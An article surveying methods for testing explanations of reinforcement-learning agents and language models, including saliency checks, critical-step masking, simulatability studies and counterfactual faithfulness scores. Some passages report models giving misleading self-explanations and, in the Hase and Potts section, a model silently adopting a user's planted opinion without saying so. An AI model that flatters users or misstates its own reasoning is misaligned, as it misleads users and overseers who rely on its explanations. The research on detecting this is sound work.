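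The other two claims came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often marked the displayed score, as if the agent used it to find its way around the board. The researchers froze the score, reset it every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so the displayed score evidently affected its play. But the score stayed about as salient whether the agent played well or badly, so the maps couldn't show how the agent used it.

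The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies tended to be more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028, and none of the other enemies showed a clear effect either.

None of the three claims held up as stated, but the narrower claim that the score influences the agent did. The agent may still sometimes aim at tunnels or avoid enemies, because in those two cases the researchers measured whether the saliency followed the edit, not whether the agent's movements did. Huber and colleagues add that a claim could fail either because the map was wrong or because people misread a correct map.

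Editing the game doesn't fully remove the problem of strange inputs, either. A score that counts down from 3,000 never appears in normal play, so its novelty may have caused some of the agent's trouble. More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use saliency maps for agents mainly for exploratory analysis, with little systematic measurement, and proposes tracking how an agent's attention changes during training.

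### Replacing actions at critical moments

Other explanations mark the moments in a run that mattered most. StateMask, a method from 2023, finds them by training a second network that can replace the agent's actions with random ones. Cheng, Wu and colleagues simplified the training by giving the second network the game's normal reward plus a small bonus for every action it replaces. The network therefore learns to keep the agent's action only when a random one would lower the game's reward by more than the bonus, and those are the critical steps.

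To test the result, researchers pick the stretch of the run with the highest average importance, make the agent act randomly there, and let it finish the run as usual. The score is

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch, and L is the length of the run. If random actions in 10 of 100 steps cost half the possible reward, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If the explanation needs 40 steps to account for 80% of the reward, it scores only log 2, or about 0.7. An explanation that marks the whole run scores at most zero.

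The simplified method had about the same fidelity as StateMask across 500 runs per test and trained 16.8% faster on average. The researchers also tested whether the critical steps were useful by continuing the agent's training partly from those steps. In a driving task, this raised the reward from 10.30 to 17.03, compared with 11.72 when they chose the steps at random. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward was nearly the same with the critical steps (3,664) as with random ones (3,649).

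These results show that the method can find steps that matter to success, but not why the agent acted as it did. The coin agent in the corridor has just enough moves to reach the coin, so one move to the left at any point makes it miss. Every step is critical whether the agent is looking for the coin or simply going right, so the loss of reward fits both explanations equally well.

The same distinction applies to features. Some methods use Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect across all combinations of the other features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values computed for an agent's policy explain its decisions but not its performance, and those computed for its estimates of future reward explain only the estimates. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore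 treats behavior, outcomes and predictions separately. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes what is measured in each case as the change in the probability of an action, in the expected reward, and in the reward that the agent's estimates predict. The coin's position would get no credit for the coin agent's action.

Researchers can learn more about the agent's reasons by changing what it sees at a critical step instead of what it does. Cheng and colleagues describe a game in which one simulated figure tries to get past another. An opponent could beat the agent by pretending to fall. Researchers identified the moments when this worked and hid the opponent's cues from the agent at those points. The agent then won much more often, which suggests that the cues had caused its mistakes.

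Random actions can also put the agent in unfamiliar situations. If a robot stumbles after one bad movement and has never learned to recover, the lost reward partly measures its inability to recover, so the step may look critical even if the robot's original choice was routine.

Recent versions of the test work on language model agents, whose steps include searches, tool calls and written reasoning. The basic procedure, described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), is to delete, replace or neutralize a step, run the agent again from there, and compare how useful the two results are. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes small corrections to a step in a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if a correction changes the final outcome. But the step that matters most to the outcome may not be the one where the agent made its decision. *Causal Agent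 Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that agents usually decide on a harmful action in an earlier step than the one that carries it out. For example, an agent might misread a refund policy early on and issue the wrong refund much later. Blocking the refund would prevent the harm, but the agent issued it because it had misread the policy.

For these agents, some edits are also natural. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten documents returned by a search and lets the agent continue with the other nine. A shorter list of results is much less strange than a screen full of noise. The agent may act differently by chance when rerun, so Shah compares the range of outcomes across multiple runs with and without the change.

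## Can people predict the agent's next action from the explanation?

Surrogate scores and masking tests compare an explanation with the agent, but they don't measure whether a person can learn from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test that does, called forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is good. For an agent, the input is a situation and the output is the next action.

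Researchers call a reader's success at this simulatability. The simplest score is the gain from having the explanation:

gain = share of actions predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it.

The subtraction matters because people can often guess what an agent will do just by looking at the situation. If 75% of people predict an action correctly without an explanation, then 80% with one is a gain of only 5 points. (Some later measures divide the gain by the room for improvement, and some use a language model as the reader.)

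### Designing a fair test

To measure how much an explanation improves predictions, researchers can compare people who see it with a group that sees the same situations without it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends adding such a group to every study, partly to check whether people are just guessing. Alternatively, the same people can answer some questions with the explanation and others without it. Half of them should then start with the explanation and half without, because people also improve with practice.

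The test situations should be new to the participants, who could otherwise answer from memory. Researchers can show the explanation next to the test situation, which tests whether people can use it immediately. Or they can show explanations of earlier actions and then ask about new situations without explanations, which tests whether people have learned something general about the agent.

Many explanations work only with the second approach. "It went up because the lower path passes the stairs" already includes the action, so nobody can use it to test whether people can predict that action. Gyevnar and Towers count this as a drawback of next-action tests, since some explanations have to include the action to make sense.

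### When the explanation contains the answer

If an explanation says "the agent will brake", a reader can predict the action perfectly without learning anything about why the agent brakes. This problem is called leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They worked with language models that gave single answers, and mostly used another model as the reader, but the same arithmetic works for people and agents:

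1. Ask readers to predict the action from the situation alone.
2. Ask them to predict it from the situation and the explanation.
3. Ask them to predict it from the explanation alone. If they succeed, count that explanation as leaking.
4. Calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the plain average of the two gains.

Here is an invented example with 100 situations:

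| Can readers guess the action from the explanation alone? | Situations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| No | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 points |
| All situations | 100 | 60 (60%) | 87 (87%) | +27 points |

The unadjusted gain is 27 points. The adjusted gain is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points, because the 20 non-leaking explanations count as much as the 80 leaking ones. The separate rows are more informative than the average because they show that the explanations helped only when they gave the action away.

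The third step is a crude test of leakage, though. If an agent has two actions and uses them equally often, a reader who learns nothing from the explanation will guess correctly half the time, so about half the explanations will count as leaking. An explanation like "the ball is dropping on the left" can also count as leaking because it lets a reader guess that the paddle will move left, even though it gives a real reason and never mentions the move.

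### Experiments with game-playing agents

Madumal, Miller and colleagues report the clearest positive result in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). They divided 120 people evenly into four groups and showed them clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. During five training clips, people in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. A causal explanation traced the action through its effects to the agent's goals. For example, the agent built supply depots to have more of them, which would eventually help it destroy enemy units and buildings. Another group saw a simpler explanation that named only the variable an action was likely to increase.

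Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose the agent's next action from a short list. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034) and the group with no explanation (p = 0.006). The group given the more detailed version did not do significantly better than either. The scale inflates all four scores, because answering "I don't know" every time would earn 8 points. When Madumal and colleagues gave no credit for that answer, the averages hardly changed. By that count, people with causal explanations were right about 68% of the time, compared with 53% for people with no explanation.

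The new clips also tested whether people could generalize. In four of them, the agent's behavior followed a causal chain from the training clips, but with different numbers. In the other four, people had to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) tested a narrower kind of learning. In its grid world, an agent had to reach a green square by going up or down past colored shapes, some of which were dangerous. The researchers rigged the first round so that every participant guessed wrong, then showed an explanation such as "going up feels safer" because the other path passed dangerous blue obstacles. Participants then predicted the agent's action on two new maps.

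Of the 81 participants, those who saw these explanations were right on both maps 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw the agent's average reward estimates for each path, 63% for those who saw a heatmap of those estimates, and 55% for those who only learned which way the agent had gone. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant. Guessing would give 25%, so people learned a fair amount just from watching the agent. The test was also easy in one respect, because people who knew which shape was dangerous had nearly everything they needed for both maps.

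*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) found no such overall benefit. Its 124 participants had never taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, the agent made 14 decisions about which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and its explanation, so an explanation could only help with later decisions. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. Reward bars split the agent's estimate of its future score into parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones.

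At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's method significantly better than people who had seen neither. But no group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions, and the results varied greatly from one decision to the next:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- At two decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than guessing.
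- At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

Information overload probably contributed to that last result. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One of them tried to rank every factor the maps had shown, while someone without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

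The longer version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes one case where the reward bars did seem to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but most people expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank. At all three decisions involving a tank, the two groups with reward bars made the best predictions. People without the bars were more likely to reason from what seemed sensible to them, and one wrote that "you need to save your territory first." If a test included only decisions where the agent does the sensible thing, people could score well by reasoning this way without knowing anything about the agent.

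In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight experienced strategy-game players could see the explanation while they predicted what would happen a few steps after a given moment. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with a causal graph of that moment, and 4 out of 8 with saliency-like ratings and the option to look back at earlier moments. Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory. They didn't report a leakage check, which would have been useful because a graph with a strong link from barracks to a certain unit may come close to showing what happens next. They say their graphs are meant to match the agent's behavior, not its internal reasoning.

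### Other questions to ask people

Agents may take hundreds of actions in one run, so predicting the next one may say little about where the agent is headed. Gyevnar and Towers describe a soldier in a small grid world that steps north (the action) to cross the nearest bridge (the sub-goal) and protect a villager (the goal). Researchers could ask about any of these:

| Task | Advantages | Drawbacks |
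|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Easy to check, and suits almost any environment | May be easy to guess; reveals little about long runs; the explanation can't include the action |
| Predict the next sub-goal | More informative about long runs; the explanation can mention the next action | No agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand |
| Pick the overall goal from a list | Easy to score, and still works if the environment varies | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal; the explanation can't fully state the goal |

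In the goal task, the correct answer is the goal that the researchers rewarded during training. If the agent learned a different goal, a participant who correctly identified that goal would be marked wrong, so researchers need to check what each agent learned before using it in the test.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked broader questions about whole strategies. They trained three Pacman agents, one rewarded with the normal game score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent, identified the objects that mattered most to it, and described its strategy. They also chose the better player from pairs of agents.

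Some participants saw clips of typical moments from the game, and others saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, the program that looks for states where the choice of action matters a lot. Half of each group also saw saliency maps on the clips. Without the maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips picked the better player in an average of 2.1 of the three comparisons, against 1.63 for those who saw typical moments and 1.5 expected from guessing. They also did significantly better at identifying the important objects.

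The saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task, although people who saw them with the HIGHLIGHTS clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088). In a shorter version of the paper, Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in a video and that participants didn't know what to conclude from them. One participant wondered whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to focus on a small area. An earlier Pacman study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that people could match saliency maps to the right game scenes. But according to Huber and colleagues, it found no clear evidence that the maps helped people predict the agent's actions.

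Researchers can also ask why an agent failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of agents that failed to make coffee in a game world. The agents had trained in an unchanging kitchen, and the researchers had then moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the scene should have looked like for the agent to act correctly.

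Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The explanation group found the cause 64.9% of the time, and the other group 26.5%. The gap was large in all four scenarios, but even with the explanation, only 27% of people noticed when an object the recipe didn't need had been removed.

This is strong evidence that the pictures helped people find the change, but weaker evidence that people understood the agent, because they could have found the answer by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, and giving one to the comparison group would have tested this. Singh and colleagues also deliberately made the agents unusually inflexible so that small changes would cause them to fail.

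### Why not just ask people if they understand?

Many studies ask people to rate how well they understand an agent or how satisfied they are with an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that these ratings measure people's opinions, not whether they can use the explanation. The ratings may also depend heavily on the participants and the wording of the questions. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect them alongside objective results, because a person who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

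Two of the experiments above show that ratings and predictions can diverge. In the StarCraft study, people given causal explanations predicted actions significantly better than people given none, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. In the grid world with dangerous shapes, people given written explanations rated them significantly more understandable (an average of 4.38 out of 5) than other groups rated reward estimates (3.28) or heatmaps (3.0), but their predictions were not significantly better than those groups' predictions. With only about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference in prediction.

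Ratings of trust are also hard to interpret. In the coffee experiment, the explanation group reported significantly more trust, even though they had watched agents fail in all four scenarios. One survey item asked participants whether they were wary of "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports instead of the agents.

### The score depends on the reader

A prediction score depends on both the explanation and its reader. For the StarCraft agent, a program predicted actions from the causal model with up to 94.7% accuracy, while people who had studied explanations from that model were right about 68% of the time. In the grid world, the models behind the explanations matched 72% to 76% of the agent's actions, yet people who read the explanations were right at least 90% of the time on each map. The programs and the people faced different situations, so these figures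 aren't directly comparable, but they show that researchers can't infer one score from the other.

How well people predict an agent's actions also depends on whether the explanation suits the way they reason. Huber and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people made such predictions after seeing examples of the agent's behavior. A computer had chosen the examples to be informative to someone who reasons in a particular way. People predicted better when they actually reasoned that way, but they seemed to reason differently in different settings.

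A true explanation can therefore get a low score because people find it hard to use. The reward bars in the strategy game showed the actual estimates the agent compared, and it always chose the action with the highest total. Yet at one of the 14 decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the wrong action.

A false explanation can also get a high score if it fits the test cases. Someone who reads that the corridor agent "goes to the coin" will predict every move correctly as long as the coin stays at the right end, even from starting squares they have never seen.

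## Does the explanation predict behavior in changed situations?

Someone who has read that the corridor agent "goes to the coin" will predict its moves wrongly when the coin is on the left. Counterfactual simulatability scores explanations by testing such predictions. A reader sees what a model did in one situation, together with an explanation, and predicts what it will do in a changed version of that situation, called a counterfactual. Changing the situation also reduces leakage, because an explanation can state the original answer without revealing the new one. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models that answer one question at a time, not from agents that take many steps.

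### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defined the idea for explanations written in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca. Its explanation was that bacon is pork and that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

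To score an explanation e, the researchers have language models write new questions related to it. A reader predicts the model's answer to each one, and the researchers drop any question for which e doesn't imply an answer. If h(x′) is the reader's prediction for a new question x′, and M(x′) is the model's actual answer, then over the remaining questions

precision = share of questions for which h(x′) = M(x′),

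generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions.

Similarity can be the overlap between the words of two questions. Suppose the language models write ten questions, the explanation implies an answer to eight, and six of those predictions are right. Precision is then 6/8, or 75%. The other two questions don't count against the explanation, so an explanation that covers very few cases can still get 100%. Generality is meant to reveal this. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions.

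Precision measures how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, not whether the explanation is true. For example, a model might answer that eagles can fly and give the reason that all birds can fly. This reason is false, but it is precise if the model also answers that penguins can fly.

Chen and colleagues tested explanations on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, with people as the readers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, both of which are now old models. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. The score could detect bad explanations, because precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had rejected.

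Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012). People's plausibility ratings agreed with one another much better (0.388), so noise in the ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make the model more predictable.

However, precision has no baseline for what readers could have guessed without the explanation.

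### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore started from the gain in accuracy, A₁ − A₀, where A₀ is a reader's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain is 1 − A₀. Dividing one by the other gives the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

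If the explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of every 30 errors, so NSG is 0.10/0.30, or one third. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative value means that the explanation made the reader less accurate.

A rise from 94% to 96% also gives an NSG of one third, but when accuracy starts that high, a few more right or wrong predictions would change the score a lot. NSG measures only the net effect, so explanations that correct 10 predictions and spoil none score the same as explanations that correct 25 and spoil 15.

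Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Others asked whether an employee would soon quit, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a car should swerve in a moral dilemma. Every test case was a single decision between two answers. For most datasets, the counterfactual was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The readers were five language models and no people, and the researchers averaged the results across the five. Four of the readers were also among the 18 models tested.

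Explanations improved the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. These are six of the 18 models:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five readers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
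| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Readers ended up predicting Claude Opus 4.5 about as accurately as Qwen 3 32B, but Claude's NSG is seven points lower because its answers were easier to predict to begin with. A lower NSG therefore doesn't always mean that readers understand a model less well.

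NSG also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on moral dilemmas, meaning that readers predicted its behavior clearly less well with its explanations than without them.

The last column of the table shows how often all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation. This ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the models with a reported figure. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. That may be too strong for some of them, because the count can include cases where readers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

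### The limit set by inconsistent answers

A model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next can't be fully predicted, however good its explanations are. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer every counterfactual question many times. They calculated that an ideal reader, who always predicts the model's most common answer to each question, would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

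The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains only a minority of the shortfall. But accounting for it separates the two models, whose scores are nearly equal. Qwen's explanations achieved about 46% of the possible score and Gemma's only about 38%. In principle, an explanation could state that the decision was close, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a model to explain its decision may also change that decision.

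### Explanations written by other models

An explanation could help readers simply because it is a sensible discussion of the case, whether or not it describes how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each family:

| Family of the model explained | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
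|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation always led to better predictions of its answers than another model's explanation did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five readers predicted a model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

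Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the table also shows that around nine tenths of the score would have remained if a different model had written the explanation. Part of the benefit may come from correcting the readers' tendency to expect an answer to change when it doesn't, and any reasonable account of the case might help with that. Qwen3-32B, for example, made this mistake in 38.8% of such cases without explanations and 20.4% with them.

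Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) used a different test and found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter their own behavior, and trained each to predict the other's. For each model, the other model's predictions were as accurate as its own.

### People and models as readers

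The results are much less encouraging when people make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With around 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

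Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, participants relied on a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Some participants had guessed correctly before the explanation changed their minds.

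Two language models did the same task as readers of explanations by three models, including GPT-4. The stronger reader gained about 15 points on average and the weaker one about 30. These gains are probably inflated because the readers could decline to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker reader was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of its gain with explanations may come from answering more often.

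A model reader's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But they had told everyone to predict only what the explanation logically implied, which leaves less room to guess differently. A model reader's score can't replace a human score unless researchers compare the two on the same task.

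Model readers may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half the time, which meant a reader that always gave the correct label would match it in 50% of cases. Yet readers given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, because they often made the same mistakes as the classifier without having learned anything about it.

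Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one set of professions, a method that linked dentists to "Dentistry" and "teeth" got the same average score as one that displayed words like "Scholarship" and "Professor". Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that readers would need the explanations. A dummy explanation that only revealed which label stood for which profession scored highest. They recommend including such a dummy in any test of this kind, along with several different readers and many cases where the model is wrong.

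### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Because the score depends only on predictions, researchers can use it to compare very different explanations. In a later study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared reasons that models wrote themselves with feature attributions, which identify influential parts of the input by altering them and observing the effect on the answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions:

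| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential features, rephrased by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words gave the reader too little context. Rephrasing made the attributions more fluent, but also much less useful than simply quoting the sentence.

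Chain of thought's lead doesn't necessarily mean it was the most faithful. Llama's reasoning text raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers, but also by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Most of its value therefore came from information about the passage, not about Llama. In one published example, the reader had to predict a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the reasoning text, the passage doesn't mention that office. A reader can predict the answer from this without knowing anything about the model.

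Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models. Explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, helped readers more than the models' chains of thought, which averaged 722. The counterfactuals in their test posed the same decision with slightly different facts, so a short statement of the deciding factors was enough. When the test is a new question about the same passage, a text that covers more of the passage is more helpful.

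### How the choice of counterfactuals decides the result

For the corridor agent, the test result depends heavily on which changes researchers make. If they only repaint the walls, "it goes to the coin" and "it goes right" both predict every move correctly. If they replace the corridor with a maze, neither explanation helps the reader much in predicting the agent's moves.

Mayne and colleagues describe three mistakes in earlier tests. Some tests changed only one factor at a time, which is too small a change to show whether an explanation captures how factors work together. For example, a model might give weight to chest pain only in older patients. Other tests inserted random words or let a language model edit the text freely, which can produce irrelevant or incoherent cases. One such method, applied to breast cancer records, created patients with medically inconsistent details.

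The remaining mistake is to use a counterfactual question that depends on knowledge outside the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

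Using real records avoids incoherent cases, but researchers still have to decide how much the records may differ. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to one, three or five features to differ, NSG fell steadily as the limit rose. The same explanations can therefore score higher or lower depending on the limit researchers choose.

The difficulty of the follow-up questions also affects the results. In the study with 28 people, participants without explanations were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% when it reversed an assumption in the original question. The effect of explanations ranged from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 6-point gain, depending on the type of follow-up.

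To find informative changes, Karvonen and colleagues started with odd behavior in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The explanation that the misleading names caused the error predicts this result.

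They turned such experiments into questions about whether a given edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. They left out the cases in between so that random variation wouldn't decide the answer. An investigator had thought the ineffective edits were promising, so a reader couldn't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

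On this test, three tools that describe a model's internal activity gave readers no benefit beyond the conversation itself. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to behave unusually. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves obvious traces inside a model, while the cause of a natural behavior is usually an ordinary detail of the prompt. The tools' output often included both the detail and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them.

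### Training models on the score

If a score measures faithfulness, developers may want to train models to raise it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this as follows:

1. Pair each question with a counterfactual. In one version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the counterfactual leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question.
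2. Have the model reason about and answer both questions.
3. Show another model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer for the original question, and have it predict the answer to the counterfactual.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that didn't.

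The improvement was large with planted cues. One score combined how often the simulator noticed that a cue had changed the answer with how often it avoided false alarms, and it rose by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. On one dataset, the share of the cue's effects that the simulator noticed rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, a user asked whether eating a spouse's donut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without saying that the user's opinion had mattered. Afterward, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

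With the more general counterfactuals, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the reasoning text wasn't responsible. Hase and Potts also tested a simulator that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning, and its accuracy rose too, because the model had become more consistent rather than better at explaining itself.

The training also did not carry over from one kind of counterfactual to the other. It raised the combined measure only from 53% to 57% on cues against an answer, such as a fake note marking the answer as incorrect.

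A higher score after training can therefore mean that the explanations changed, that the behavior changed, or that the model learned to do well on one kind of test. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use separate training methods to produce the first two changes. They asked a language model to state rules for when it would refuse a request. When they trained the rules to fit the behavior, another model's predictions of refusals improved from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behavior to fit the rules, failures on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Similarly, if someone trained the corridor agent to follow the coin, the same explanation, "it goes to the coin", would become true.

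A score used in training is more convincing if researchers can check it against a known truth. Pres and colleagues did this by teaching a model to imitate the flips of 100 biased coins. For half of the coins, the model saw only the flips and never the bias. They then trained it to state biases that matched its own flips for 40 of those coins, and tested it on the other 10. The fit between the stated biases and the model's actual flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The stated biases fit the coins' true biases about as well (0.63). The model had learned to report its behavior more accurately, including for coins it hadn't practiced on.

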